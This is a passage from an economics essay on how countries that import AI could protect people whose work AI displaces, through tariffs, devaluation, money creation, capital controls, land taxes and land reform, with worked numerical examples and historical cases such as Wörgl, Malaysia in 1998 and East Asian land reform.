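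Under Levy Yeyati's bargaining formula, a moderate duty on cheap AI mainly taxes the supplier's profit and has little effect on jobs. If a task costs $10 when a person does it and $1 when an AI agent does, and the supplier and buyer split the saving equally, the price is $5.50. A 20% duty raises what the buyer pays by only 10 cents, to $5.60, and lowers what the supplier receives to $4.67. The agent still gets the task because it still costs the buyer much less than the person would. To make the person cheaper, the duty would have to exceed 900%, and at that rate it would raise no money because nobody would buy the agent's service.

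Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, show that a higher price for AI can even hurt the workers AI has displaced. In one example, a country sells two goods at world prices, and both industries employ skilled and unskilled workers. Only one industry uses AI. As AI gets cheaper, it first replaces unskilled workers in that industry, which expands and hires more skilled workers. Unskilled wages fall, and a tariff on AI would raise them. But if AI becomes so cheap that it replaces skilled workers too, the industry's remaining workers are disproportionately unskilled. A higher AI price would then shrink the industry and push unskilled wages down again. Athey and Scott Morton use the term "double harm" for workers losing when cheap AI arrives and losing more when its supplier raises the price.

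Athey and Scott Morton's main model has two industries that serve only local customers, and a foreign monopolist that charges firms both for access to its AI and for each use. The usage fee raises customers' prices. The access fee discourages new firms from opening, which leaves customers with less choice. If a government caps one fee, the supplier raises the other, so a regulator would have to control both. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that controlling both fees, together with policies that find work for the displaced, can raise national welfare. An importing state could probably enforce such caps only if the supplier preferred selling at the capped price to leaving the market.

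The cost of human work limits what a supplier can charge. In the bargaining example, if a subsidy cuts an employer's cost of hiring a person from $10 to $5, the price of the agent falls from $5.50 to $3, even if the employer never hires anyone for the task. The price rises when people lose their skills. If bookkeepers have had so little practice that they need twice as many hours, hiring a person costs $20, and the supplier can charge $10.50 when the contract comes up for renewal. No single firm can prevent this by keeping a few bookkeepers, because the price depends on how many skilled people the country has left.

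This is perhaps the best economic argument for a limited quota or procurement rule. If public offices kept some of their accounts by hand and trained new staff to do it, private firms would have a credible alternative when they renegotiated with an AI supplier. Levy Yeyati points out that a rival foreign supplier can serve the same purpose if customers can switch to it cheaply. Even where a human reserve is worth having, it would employ only a fraction of the people who used to do the work.

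### India's reserved products

India tried for decades to protect labor-intensive work. From 1967, it reserved a growing list of manufactured products, eventually more than 800, for small firms, which it expected to employ more people per rupee of capital. The law defined a small firm by the value of its machinery, so a successful workshop had a reason not to buy another machine. After India lifted its remaining import quotas in 2001, foreign factories of any size could sell many goods in India that large Indian firms were not allowed to make for the home market. The government removed most products from the list between 1997 and 2008, and the last 20 in 2015.

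*In with the Big, Out with the Small* (2017), by Leslie Martin, Shanthi Nataraj and Ann Harrison, examines what happened when India stopped reserving certain products for small firms. The paper compares districts by how much of these products they had made and when each product came off the reserved list. Employment and wages grew faster in districts that had made more of the reserved products. Small firms that had relied on the reservation shrank, but new firms and firms the policy had held back added more jobs than were lost.

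For a government worried about jobs in 2007, this is unusually clear evidence that the protection was reducing the employment it was meant to preserve. It is less informative about transformative AI, because the larger Indian factories still needed people. A fully automated factory could take over the same market without hiring anyone, and the jobs lost in the small workshops would not be replaced.

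### Infant industries

The classic argument for temporary protection is that a new industry needs time to learn before it can face foreign competitors. During the Napoleonic Wars, a blockade kept British yarn out of parts of France. Ossa and Redding cite research by Réka Juhász, who found that French cotton spinning developed behind the blockade and remained competitive after the wars. Even when an industry succeeds in this way, a tariff is justified only if the later gains outweigh the early losses, including the higher prices customers paid in the meantime.

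South Korea protected and subsidized steel, ships and chemicals in the 1970s, and tied much of its support to export success, so firms that failed to sell abroad risked losing their cheap loans. The favored industries grew, though Ossa and Redding find less evidence that the country as a whole was better off. Many Latin American governments protected firms that sold mainly at home and faced little pressure to improve. Brazil reserved its market for small computers for national companies in the 1980s, and its businesses paid more for machines that lagged behind foreign ones. It ended the policy in the early 1990s.

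The infant-industry argument supports protecting an industry until it can compete. Ten more years behind a tariff will not make human translators cheaper than AI, and the gap will probably widen in that time. The argument can support a domestic AI industry, but such an industry may need few workers, so its value to the population would lie in its profits. *Tariffs and Technological Hegemony* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2025) models how a country might win those profits from abroad. A tariff on high-tech imports reduces the earnings of foreign firms, which then invest less in innovation, and scarce researchers and venture capital move to the country with the tariff. That country's firms are less productive at first because they lose access to good foreign inputs. The rest of the world loses more than the country gains, and if the other side retaliates, both can end up poorer. Fornaro and Wolf consider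 research subsidies a better tool.

### US tariffs since 2018

The United States raised tariffs in several waves in 2018 and 2019, and raised them much further in 2025 and 2026. American buyers paid almost the entire cost of the 2018 and 2019 tariffs. According to Ossa and Redding, import prices including the tariff rose by about as much as the tariff, and imports of the affected goods fell by 25 to 30%. Studies of the newer tariffs also find that foreign exporters absorbed little of the cost. This is surprising because such a large economy should be able to force foreign sellers to cut their prices. However, the usual method compares goods and countries with one another, so it could miss a general fall in foreign costs.

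The US tariffs of 2018–19 cost the country as a whole little. Ossa and Redding report one estimate that buyers of imports lost $51 billion, or 0.27% of GDP, but that the net loss was only $7.2 billion, or 0.04%, after adding tariff revenue and American producers' gains. That loss would have been worthwhile if the tariffs had created many jobs, but manufacturing industries that were more exposed to them lost employment relative to others. Protection from foreign competitors helped these industries, but more expensive imported parts and other countries' retaliation hurt them more. China's share of US imports fell from about 21% in 2017 to 16% in 2022, and much of that share went to Vietnam and Mexico.

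Almost every business, from dentists to shipyards, would use foreign AI as an input, so a tariff on it would resemble the US tariffs on inputs such as steel, which destroyed jobs. But AI is more likely than steel to replace the workers who use it, so a firm that has to pay more for AI may keep its staff. That depends on how much less AI costs than workers, and if agents are very cheap, even a large duty would not close the gap.

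### Duties on electronic transmissions

In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They repeatedly renewed this moratorium, which lasted until 2026 apart from a gap of about two years from 1999. The World Trade Institute (2026) notes that "electronic transmissions" covers the transmission itself and, on some interpretations, the content. A duty on a downloaded AI model, or on answers from a model abroad, could therefore have broken the agreement.

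The moratorium expired at the end of March 2026, after a ministerial meeting in Cameroon failed to extend it. According to the US government, 164 members had agreed to extend it to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension (USTR, *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference*, 2026). Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported in October that the moratorium was still lapsed, so WTO members were under no general ban on such duties at that time.

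Many of them had accepted a similar ban elsewhere. In March, 66 members representing about 70% of world trade, by PwC's (2026) count, decided to go ahead with a separate agreement on electronic commerce that forbids these duties among its participants. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) put the number at 67 in October and reported that other members were still preventing the agreement from becoming part of WTO rules. The agreement can still bind its participants. Several bilateral agreements with the United States also contain a ban, according to *MC14*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The firm expected the lapse to have little immediate effect, partly because governments need time to set up a way to collect the duties.

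A country outside all these agreements still has to check its promises on trade in services. If it has promised to treat foreign computer services the same as domestic ones, a charge on foreign AI alone could break that promise. The moratorium never covered ordinary domestic taxes, which apply to local and foreign suppliers alike. A government that imposes a duty also has to consider how the suppliers' home countries might respond. After the meeting in Cameroon, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, wrote that his country would pursue its trade policy regionally, bilaterally and, "where necessary, unilaterally".

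## What can a national currency do for people without earnings?

A government with its own currency can devalue it, which means deliberately lowering its exchange value. This makes all imports more expensive at once and helps exporters, because foreigners can buy the country's work for fewer dollars. A tariff raises import prices one product at a time and tends to hurt exporters. The government can also create money to pay people who earn nothing, and limit how much money leaves the country. These powers can put idle people to work and shift purchasing power from some residents to others, but they are much weaker when the population needs something from abroad and has little to sell in return.

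### Devaluing to compete with AI

Suppose a clerk processes insurance claims for a foreign company. She earns 400 pesos a day, which costs the company $20 at an exchange rate of 20 pesos to the dollar, and an AI agent can do the same work for $8. If the peso falls to 50 to the dollar, her wage costs the company only $8 and she can keep her job.

She pays for this when she goes shopping. Imports now cost two and a half times as many pesos, so if 40% of her spending went on imports, the goods she used to buy with a day's wage cost 640 pesos instead of 400. Her pay, fixed in pesos, buys about 63% of what it did. If the price of the agent then drops to $2, the peso has to fall to 200 to the dollar for her to match it, and her pay buys about 22%. In general,

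Real pay = 1 / (1 − m + m × W/A)

where m is the share of her spending that went on imports, W is her original wage in dollars and A is the dollar cost of the AI that could replace her. Once A is small, each further halving of the cost of AI roughly halves what her pay will buy. At 20 cents, it would buy 2.5% of the old basket.

People buy fewer imports when prices rise, so the formula overstates the loss for a family that can switch from foreign cheese to local cheese, but a family that needs imported insulin can't switch. The formula also assumes that local prices don't change, though a baker who uses foreign fuel will probably charge more for bread.

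If the clerk gets a raise to 640 pesos, enough to restore her old standard of living, she costs $12.80 and the agent is cheaper again. The peso would then have to fall to 80 per dollar, imports would become even more expensive, and she would need another raise. A devaluation keeps her competitive only if she accepts a lower standard of living.

A weaker currency also cuts the real incomes of nurses and pensioners, who were not competing with AI. A wage subsidy of 240 pesos a day would bring the clerk's cost to her employer down to $8 at the old exchange rate without raising the nurse's shopping bill. But the state would have to collect the money from someone, and a government that cannot raise taxes may prefer to weaken the currency, which cuts real pay without a vote.

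Devaluing the currency can save jobs where AI is only slightly cheaper than people. It can also help those who sell foreigners something AI cannot copy, such as a week at a particular beach. If AI keeps getting cheaper, the government has to devalue again and again, and at some point workers' real pay falls below the lowest wage they will accept and they stop working anyway.

A weaker peso also raises the price of imported AI for local employers, from 160 pesos for the $8 agent to 400. Whether this helps workers depends on how firms use the AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes Rojas, Toledo and Rodríguez Repeti, 2026) models a Latin American economy where about half of all workers have informal jobs, outside labor law and the tax system. In the model, cheaper AI pushes people toward informal work when it replaces formal workers, and creates formal jobs when it complements them. A devaluation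 makes AI more expensive, so it should protect formal jobs in the first case and destroy some in the second.

### Undervaluation and growth

Evidence suggests that a cheap currency can raise growth as well as preserve existing jobs. In *The Real Exchange Rate and Economic Growth*, Rodrik (2008) examined up to 188 countries over five-year periods from 1950 to 2004. Prices are normally lower in poor countries, so he counted a currency as undervalued only if prices were lower than the country's income would predict. In developing countries, a 50% undervaluation was associated with about 1.3 percentage points more growth in income per person each year. He found no reliable effect in rich countries.

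Rodrik argues that weak courts and missing know-how hold back factories and other exporters more than they hold back barbers. A cheap currency partly makes up for this by making exporting more profitable, and the country shifts toward industry. The finding is less certain than the figure suggests. Razmi, Rapetti and Skott found that the contrast between rich and poor countries depends on where the line is drawn. Countries that save a lot may also tend to have both cheap currencies and fast growth.

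Even if Rodrik is right about the past, much of the benefit to ordinary people came from factories that needed to hire them, and automated factories would not need to.

### Dutch disease and the effect of AI on exchange rates

Governments do not fully control how expensive their countries are for foreigners. Economists named Dutch disease after what happened when the Netherlands began exporting large amounts of natural gas in the 1960s. Foreign buyers needed guilders to pay for the gas, so the guilder strengthened and Dutch manufacturers found it harder to sell abroad. Spending the gas money at home also pushed up wages and local prices, which made exporting even less profitable.

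Data centers could cause Dutch disease in a host state. If AI companies' payments for sites and electricity strengthen the peso from 20 per dollar to 15, the clerk's 400 pesos cost her employer almost $27 instead of $20, making it even harder for her to compete with an $8 agent. But imports become a quarter cheaper, so people with a fixed income in pesos, including those who live on a public payment, can buy about 11% more. The stronger peso harms those who still sell their work abroad, and it could harm everyone later if the AI companies leave after the other export industries have closed. The government can limit the peso's rise by keeping some of the income in foreign assets.

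In Rodrik's model, a transfer to foreigners weakens the currency and makes exporting more profitable. A state's payments for imported AI should tend to do the same, though the country has to give up the money first.

Exchange rates have usually given some protection to countries that fall behind in technology. When a rich country's factories become more productive, wages rise throughout its economy, even for barbers who cut hair no faster than before. Haircuts then cost more, the whole country becomes expensive, and poorer countries find it easier to compete. Economists call this the Balassa-Samuelson effect.

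AI may weaken that protection, according to *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025). The paper projects large productivity gains in services that countries mostly do not trade, such as education and health care, with the largest gains in rich countries. These services would become cheaper there, so the dollar and other rich countries' currencies would lose value in real terms, especially against those of poorer countries. In the more optimistic of two scenarios, output after ten years is 5.4% higher in the United States and 2.7% higher in low-income countries. Poorer countries would fall further behind, and their workers would become relatively more expensive.

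The predicted change is modest, and it comes from a model that assumes no unemployment and free movement of workers between industries. The model also treats schools and clinics as local services, whereas accounting done by foreign agents is an import, and paying for it weakens the currency. It is unclear which effect would be stronger in an importing state, so its government should not rely on the exchange rate to adjust in its workers' favor.

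### Creating money to pay people

A government cannot run out of its own currency. Suppose a town has unemployed builders, spare timber and a school with a leaking roof. The government can create money and hire the builders, who then buy bread from a baker able to bake more. The town gets a repaired roof and more bread, and prices need not rise much because people are producing more. New money works here because the workers and materials were already available and nobody was paying to use them.

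Creating more of its own currency does not get a country more foreign chips, fuel or medicine unless its exports rise. Suppose exports earn $50 million a month and residents spend 1 billion pesos a month on imports, so the exchange rate is 20 pesos to the dollar. The central bank then creates 1,000 pesos a month for each of a million people without earnings, and each of them spends 400 pesos on imports. Buyers now offer 1.4 billion pesos for the same $50 million, and the peso falls to 28 to the dollar. The recipients get two-sevenths of the imports and everyone else gets less, but the country imports no more in total than before. The peso falls further when the bakers and builders who received the other 600 pesos buy imports too.

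This may be a fairer way to share the medicine, but it amounts to a tax on everyone who holds or earns pesos. The government could instead impose a tax openly and choose who pays it.

In a growing economy people want to hold more money, so the state can issue new money every year without raising prices. If people hold money worth a tenth of a year's output and the economy grows by 10%, the state can issue about 1% of output. A home state with an AI boom could issue more, but even growth of 30% a year would allow only about 3% of output, far too little to support most of a population.

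Germany went far beyond any such limit in 1923. That January, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, its main coal and steel district, because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. The German government urged workers there not to cooperate and supported them largely with newly created money. The country had lost much of its coal and had to import more, while the idle miners still had wages to spend. A dollar cost about 18,000 marks in January and 4.2 trillion in November, when the government introduced a new currency. The Ruhr payments worsened inflation that was already severe in 1922.

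Under transformative AI, idle workers would not leave the same gap in production, because machines would do their work. If the machines are in the country, the state can tax their output and has little need to print money. If the machines are abroad, their owners have no reason to accept more of the country's currency than they want to spend on its goods and assets.

### Wörgl and Argentina's barter clubs

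Towns and private groups have also created money to put idle people to work. In 1932 the Austrian town of Wörgl, which had 4,300 inhabitants and about 350 unemployed, began paying for public works with its own "labor certificates", which it accepted for taxes. Each month the holder had to buy a stamp worth 1% of the note's value, so people spent the notes quickly.

*A sustainable miracle?* (Jeremy September, 2026) reports that only about 8,000 schillings' worth of notes circulated at a time, yet the town carried out about 100,000 schillings' worth of work, including roads, a bridge and a ski jump. Only 12,000 schillings of that came from a government credit. The notes kept returning to the town hall as tax payments, so the town could spend each one about eleven times. Unemployment in the town reportedly fell by a quarter while it rose by 19% in Austria as a whole.

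The notes were of little use outside the town. Wörgl owed about 1.3 million schillings to a bank in Innsbruck, which would not accept the notes, and the debt hardly changed. Residents could exchange their notes for national money at a 2% fee, and many did. One account puts these exchanges at 34,500 schillings in nine months, and other records imply 66,300. The town had reportedly set aside only 12,000 to back the notes. The documents that might explain this no longer exist, so nobody knows how much of the "miracle" depended on ordinary schillings.

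People also wanted the notes because they owed the town so much in back taxes. They paid off about two-thirds of that within a year, by the mayor's figures, and demand might have faded once they had paid the rest. This problem would be worse for people without earnings, who owe little tax. Their currency would need other taxpayers, such as landowners or AI companies, who had to obtain it to pay their taxes. Wörgl never had to solve this problem, because Austria's central bank banned the scheme after 170 mayors met to hear about copying it. The town withdrew its notes in September 1933.

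American towns tried similar notes with less success. The Cleveland Fed's *Stamp Scrip* (2008) cites a count of 95 issues, most worth $300 to $500. No issue above $2,000 succeeded. Most issues required a new stamp at every purchase instead of every week or month, which penalized spending, and workers refused to use the notes.

Argentina's barter clubs began in 1995 with 30 people and spread as recession and then the financial collapse of 2001 left many Argentines short of pesos. Members paid one another in club credits for things like home-cooked food and haircuts. About a million people belonged by 2001, and *El trueque solidario* (Fernández Mayo) gives a figure of more than seven million for 2002, which would be nearly a fifth of the population. By that November, *The Rise and Fall of the Great Bartering Network* (Valente, 2002) was describing a collapse as rapid as the boom, with inflation,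 counterfeit credits, shortages and members leaving. *Sustainability of the Argentine Complementary Currency Systems* (Gómez, 2012) points out that some clubs held up better than others.

The clubs helped people with useful skills find each other when national money was scarce. The same could happen among people the AI economy does not employ, as in the earlier example of the baker and the roofer. But a credit could buy only what some member had to sell, and issuing more credits did not put more goods on the stalls.

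### Malaysia's capital controls

When a government devalues or creates money, residents and foreign investors may rush to sell the currency before it loses more value. Governments can restrict such outflows with capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money across the border. Malaysia imposed them in September 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, when traders, mostly in Singapore, were borrowing its currency, the ringgit, to bet on its fall. Malaysia made this offshore trade illegal, barred foreigners from taking most investments out for a year, fixed the exchange rate at 3.80 ringgit to the dollar and cut interest rates. It did not restrict payments for trade or the profits of foreign-owned factories.

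The capital controls Malaysia imposed in September 1998 held. *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?* (Kaplan and Rodrik 2002) reports little evasion and no sign of a black market in dollars. It is less clear that the controls helped the economy. The paper compares Malaysia after September 1998 with Thailand and South Korea after they turned to the IMF for loans in 1997. On that basis, Malaysia recovered faster, and its workers lost fewer jobs and less pay. But Malaysia generally does worse if all three countries are compared from September 1998.

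Kaplan and Rodrik have good reason to shift the dates, because by September 1998 the panic had eased in the other two countries while pressure on the ringgit was at its peak. But their conclusion assumes that Malaysia would otherwise have entered an IMF program like its neighbors'. The controls also had a political side. The prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, dismissed his rival Anwar Ibrahim within hours of fixing the exchange rate, and critics accused the government of using the controls to rescue its friends' businesses.

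When Malaysia imposed capital controls in 1998, it needed time for a panic to pass, and foreigners still wanted what its factories made. A country whose exports AI has displaced could wait much longer without recovering its export earnings. Capital controls might still keep wealthy residents' savings where the state can tax them. But they could also stop an ordinary family from buying shares in foreign AI companies, which may be one of the few investments that gain value as the family's wages fall.

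### Leaving a currency by phone

Malaysia was able to enforce its rules through banks and brokers. But today a resident with a phone can buy a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The IMF's *Stablecoins* (2026) puts the total value of these tokens at around $300 billion, nearly 99% of it in dollar-denominated tokens, and warns that they could spread faster than earlier ways of switching to foreign money.

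In July 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published *Dollarisation and monetary control* (Hofmann, Mehrotra and Paulick 2026), which compares stablecoins with foreign-currency bank accounts using data from more than 130 economies. Foreign-currency accounts typically hold about 5% of all deposits where residents need official approval to open one, and over 30% where they do not. But median stablecoin inflows were between 1 and 1.5% of GDP whether or not a country restricted the use of stablecoins across its border. In a closer study of 12 Latin American countries, limits on accounts reduced dollar deposits, but no type of restriction had a statistically significant effect on stablecoin inflows.

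This evidence is early, since the global comparison's data on stablecoin restrictions cover only 2022 and 2023. The inflows are estimates based partly on web traffic to crypto exchanges, which users can disguise. Countries with restrictions might also have had larger inflows without them. Stablecoin flows are still small beside dollar deposits, and the IMF notes that the market has barely grown in the past year. Hofmann and colleagues' results suggest that existing controls do not work well on stablecoins, but leave open whether better ones could. The IMF proposes extending controls to the businesses where people exchange local money for tokens. This would not cover people who trade directly with each other from private wallets, and covering foreign exchanges would require other governments' help.

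A government can raise less by creating money when people can easily switch out of its currency. Suppose the economy is not growing and people hold pesos worth a tenth of a year's output. To raise 2% of output a year by printing money, the government needs roughly 20% inflation. If people move half of those pesos into stablecoins, it needs roughly 40%, which gives the remaining holders a stronger reason to switch too. People may not return to pesos when inflation ends. Hofmann and colleagues found that in countries that had escaped five-year average inflation above 100%, foreign currency still made up about half of all deposits four years later.

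A person who lives on a monthly payment in pesos spends most of it on food and rent and has little left to convert into dollar tokens. A resident who wants a token also has to find someone willing to sell one for pesos. When many people try to buy tokens at once, the peso falls, and those who still depend on peso payments can buy less.

Ecuador and Panama use the US dollar instead of a currency of their own, so their governments cannot devalue or print money to pay people, but they also cannot erode residents' savings by doing so. A state that wants to keep its own currency in use can require people and companies to pay their taxes in it. This creates steady demand for the currency only if the state can tax something that the owner cannot move abroad.

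## How much can land policy provide?

Land is the best-known example of a tax base that owners cannot move abroad. People need it for homes and food, and AI companies need some of it for data centers, preferably near cheap power and water. These uses compete, so a government must choose how much land to keep for its people and how much to let others use for payment. That choice depends partly on how much money it could collect.

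### Taxing land without shrinking it

A bare plot that would rent for $1,000 a year sells for $20,000 if investors want a 5% return. If the state then starts taxing whoever owns it $600 a year, the owner cannot respond by producing less land. Leaving the plot idle does not reduce the tax either, because the tax depends on the value of the bare plot, not on what stands there. The use that earned the most before the tax still earns the most after it. A tax on buildings, by contrast, would lead some owners to build fewer floors.

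In theory, a land value tax changes only the price of land. Buyers pay $8,000 for a plot that leaves its owner $400 a year after tax, a 5% return, so the whole loss falls on whoever owned the plot when the state announced the tax. Henry George popularized the tax in 1879. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect it to become more valuable as wages shrink and governments need other things to tax.

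The tax cannot exceed the rent. If the state demanded $1,200 a year, the owner would lose $200 by keeping the plot and would abandon it. Governments usually charge a percentage of the land's price, which falls as the tax rises, so the revenue from a plot is

Revenue = R × t / (i + t)

where R is the yearly rent, i is the return investors want and t is the tax rate. With a rent of $1,000 and a return of 5%, a 5% tax raises $500 and a 20% tax raises $800. No rate raises more than $1,000.

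Assessors also have to separate the land from what people have done to it. Trammell points out that farmland has a single price that includes both the soil and the irrigation system. If the tax covers both, farmers have less reason to repair their canals. Mineral deposits raise a similar problem, because a heavy tax on known deposits discourages companies from looking for new ones. Korinek and Lockwood show that when a government cannot tell fixed resources from ordinary capital, it should tax the mixture more heavily than it would tax capital alone, because part of the tax falls on resources whose supply it cannot reduce.

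Denmark taxes land separately from buildings, and a 2007 municipal reform raised the land tax rate in some places and lowered it in others. *Land Tax Changes and Full Capitalisation* (Høj, Jørgensen and Schou, 2018) found that house prices moved by the full value of the future taxes, as theory predicts. *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation* (Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding, 2024) followed the same reform until 2019, compared neighboring municipalities, and found almost no effect on prices. At the Danish rental yield of 3.4%, an extra $100 of yearly tax should cut the price of a home by about $2,900, but the 2024 paper's estimates rule out a fall of more than about $1,250.

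Nielsson and colleagues also found that higher land taxes did not reduce building, so the tax still looks efficient. But if prices do not fall, the original owner can sell and leave the buyer to pay the tax. Tenants may pay some of it too, since Danish rent rules often let landlords add it to the rent. People without wages might then pay part of the tax meant to support them. If the state returned the money in equal payments, tenants in small homes would probably still receive more than they paid, because they occupy less land than average.

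### A ceiling of about $500 a head

In *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc (2024) added up the income from energy, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture and found that natural resources account for about 5% of world income. The share has shown no trend over half a century, even though the world's population doubled in that time.

If resource rents made up 5% of a country's income, matching the world's share, a state with an income of $10,000 per person could collect at most $500 per person a year, even if it took every dollar of rent. That is $1.37 a day, compared with the $15 that the cleaner in the opening example needed. Many households would welcome an extra $500 for each member, but it could not replace their wages.

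Governments collect far less today. According to the IMF, property taxes, which cover buildings as well as land, raised about 0.1% of GDP in sub-Saharan Africa and emerging Asia in 2021, 1.4% in the rich countries of the OECD and 3% in the United States. In a country with a GDP of $10,000 per person, those shares would be $10, $140 and $300 per person. A poor country could raise its property tax revenue many times over before nearing the ceiling, but it would first need a reliable record of who owns what.

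The 5% figure leaves out urban land. Trammell notes that including it raises the share considerably, because people pay a lot to live near one another and a whole city cannot easily move to avoid a tax. Other fixed resources, such as radio frequencies and satellite orbits, would add a little. An oil exporter can collect far more than 5% of its income, and a crowded country without minerals may collect less. The tax also reaches foreign owners, who, according to Trammell, hold about half of South Africa's natural resources.

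### Could AI raise land rents?

The ceiling on what land can provide would rise with the economy even if land's share of income stayed the same. If income grew from $10,000 to $100,000 a head, a 5% share would grow from $500 to $5,000. But a country's land rents rise only if somebody wants to use its land. The world economy could grow tenfold while rents in an importing state hardly rose.

Land's share would rise if machines and computing became plentiful while good sites stayed scarce. Trammell expects it to approach 100% in the very long run, once solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but thinks it may stay low for a long time before that. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that a tax on land or energy would eventually work much like a tax on capital, because the machines that limit growth would need both land and energy.

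Cheap automated goods do not guarantee higher rents. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models households that divide their resources among automated goods, a fixed resource such as land, and everything else. The rent depends on what they have left after paying for the automated goods:

Total rent = b × (M − C)

Here M is households' total resources, C is what they spend on automated goods, and b is the share of the remainder that they spend on land. Suppose M is 100, C is 40 and b is one half, so rents are 30. AI then cuts the price of automated goods to a tenth of what it was. If households buy five times as many, they spend only 20 on them and rents rise to 40. If they buy fifteen times as many, they spend 60 and rents fall to 20.

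Song's formula is an accounting result that follows from how the model's households divide their spending, and it is a good argument against the view that cheap goods must make landowners rich. However, the model's automated industry uses no land. In reality, data centers and power plants would also bid for sites, so rents are more likely to rise than the model implies.

Land can cost more than its future rents are worth, so high land prices don't prove that rents are high either. In *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation*, Hirano and Toda (2024) show how this overvaluation can arise. They observe that land has become less important in production, yet real estate makes up more than half of household wealth in major countries. A government that taxes land based on its price during an overvaluation boom could lose much of its revenue when the boom ends.

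Most homeowners are unlikely to gain much from AI's demand for land. Most of a typical house's value comes from the building, which wears out, and from being near other people. The median American house costs $411,000, which Trammell calculates would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A billionaire might bid for the most beautiful beach in the world, but not for a family home outside Kansas City, and the home is no use for making chips. If people stop commuting to jobs, homes near those jobs may lose value. That would hurt owners who were counting on their house as savings and shrink the tax base of many cities, but help anyone who only needs somewhere to live.

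### Giving people land

A government can also give people land directly. After 1945, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did this on a scale that few other market economies have matched. Japan's government bought nearly all the farmland of absentee landlords, and much of what resident landlords rented out, at prices that inflation soon made trivial. It sold the land to the tenants. Tenants farmed nearly half of Japan's farmland before the reform and about a tenth afterward. South Korea limited holdings to three hectares. Taiwan capped rents at 37.5% of the main crop, sold public land to farmers, and then made landlords sell most of what they owned above about three hectares.

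Once he had paid for the land, a tenant who used to hand over half his harvest could double his income this way without growing more rice. The effect on production is less certain. The economists Oliver Kim and Jen-Kuan Wang compared Taiwanese townships where the reforms affected different amounts of land. They found that distributing public land raised rice yields, while breaking up private estates moved workers into manufacturing without raising yields. All three countries were also building schools and export factories, so land reform can explain only part of their later prosperity.

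India's results are more disputed. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess compared 16 Indian states, which passed land laws at different times, from 1958 to 1992. They counted each state's laws, allowed four years for them to take effect, and found that states with more land reform had less poverty. Ghatak and Roy (2007), in *Land reform and agricultural productivity in India*, found that such laws lowered farm productivity, mainly through limits on how much land one person could own. Both findings may be right, since poor people can gain from a larger share of the harvest even if the total harvest shrinks.

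India's ownership limits redistributed very little land. The authorities declared only 1.7% of the country's cultivated area surplus and distributed about 1%. Landowners evaded the laws by using their political connections, registering fields in relatives' names and moving tenants from plot to plot to keep them from acquiring rights. West Bengal, where a left-wing government enforced the laws, had about 3% of India's land but distributed almost 20% of all the surplus land. Ghatak and Roy found no loss of productivity there.

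Rules that protected tenants also had mixed effects. *The Regulation of Land Markets* (Besley, Leight and colleagues, 2011) found that, about 30 years after most of these reforms, areas with stricter regulation had less unequal land distribution and higher wages. But landowners there had become less willing to rent, and low-caste families who could not borrow to buy land were more likely to have none. *Land Reforms, Poverty Reduction, and Economic Growth* (Deininger, Jin and Nagarajan) reports that the benefits of Indian land reform seem to have declined over time. If AI does the farm work, the wage benefit disappears, because higher farm wages help only people who still have farm jobs.

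### Living from a small farm

Land can protect people who lose their wages, at least for a while. In early 2009 Chinese officials estimated that about 20 million rural migrants had lost their city jobs in the financial crisis and gone home. Many had a right to village land that they could not sell, so they had somewhere to live and something to eat. Most could look for city jobs again as the economy recovered. But a family whose labor had permanently lost its value would have to live off its plot for good.

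A hectare that yields two tonnes of milled rice can feed about eight people. If a family of five eats 1.2 tonnes and sells the rest at $400 a tonne, it earns $320 a year, which has to pay for fertilizer, clothes, school and medicine. If automated farms then halve the price of rice, the family still eats but earns only $160. The plot protects the family's diet much better than its income. A closed economy could keep the price up, but everyone without land would then pay more for food.

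Many countries could not give every family a hectare. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person, and much of it is drier or less fertile than a rice paddy. Ghatak and Roy cite a calculation that even if India had fully enforced its limits on land ownership and given all the land above those limits to the landless, the plots would have been too small to reduce poverty much. For most city dwellers, a secure home with a low rent would be more useful than farmland.

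### Limits on selling

People who receive land can lose it. In 1887 the US Congress passed the Dawes Act, which divided many American Indian reservations into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. The government was to hold each plot in trust for 25 years, after which the owner could sell it and had to pay property tax on it. A 1906 law let officials end the trust early, sometimes without the owner's consent. Indian landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress stopped the policy.

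Most of that loss came from land that the government took or declared "surplus" and opened to settlers, so the right to sell explains only part of it. But individual owners also lost tens of millions of acres through tax debts, mortgages, fraud and sales under pressure. Many had little cash income, and an owner in that position can lose a good farm over a small tax bill. The same could happen to redundant workers if a land value tax applied to their homes. If a new data center nearby raised rents, a family with no wages would owe more tax on a plot that produced no more food. A government could exempt a basic home and garden, or make sure that the family's share of the revenue covered its tax.

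Trammell argues that selling assets would become more dangerous under full automation because people could no longer rebuild their wealth from wages. Today a man who gambles away his farm can get a job, but under full automation he and his heirs might never recover. Bans on selling family land are an old way to limit how fast people can spend down what they own, and Trammell suggests that a state may eventually need such limits.

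The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 took a collective approach. Alaska Natives gave up their claims to most of the state, including aboriginal hunting and fishing rights, and received about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. The land went to about 200 village corporations and 12 regional ones. Each eligible person born by the day of the settlement could get 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most also got shares in a village one. Shareholders could not sell their shares for 20 years. Many feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land once the ban ended, so Congress extended it in 1987 unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. Congress also protected undeveloped land from property taxes and most creditors.

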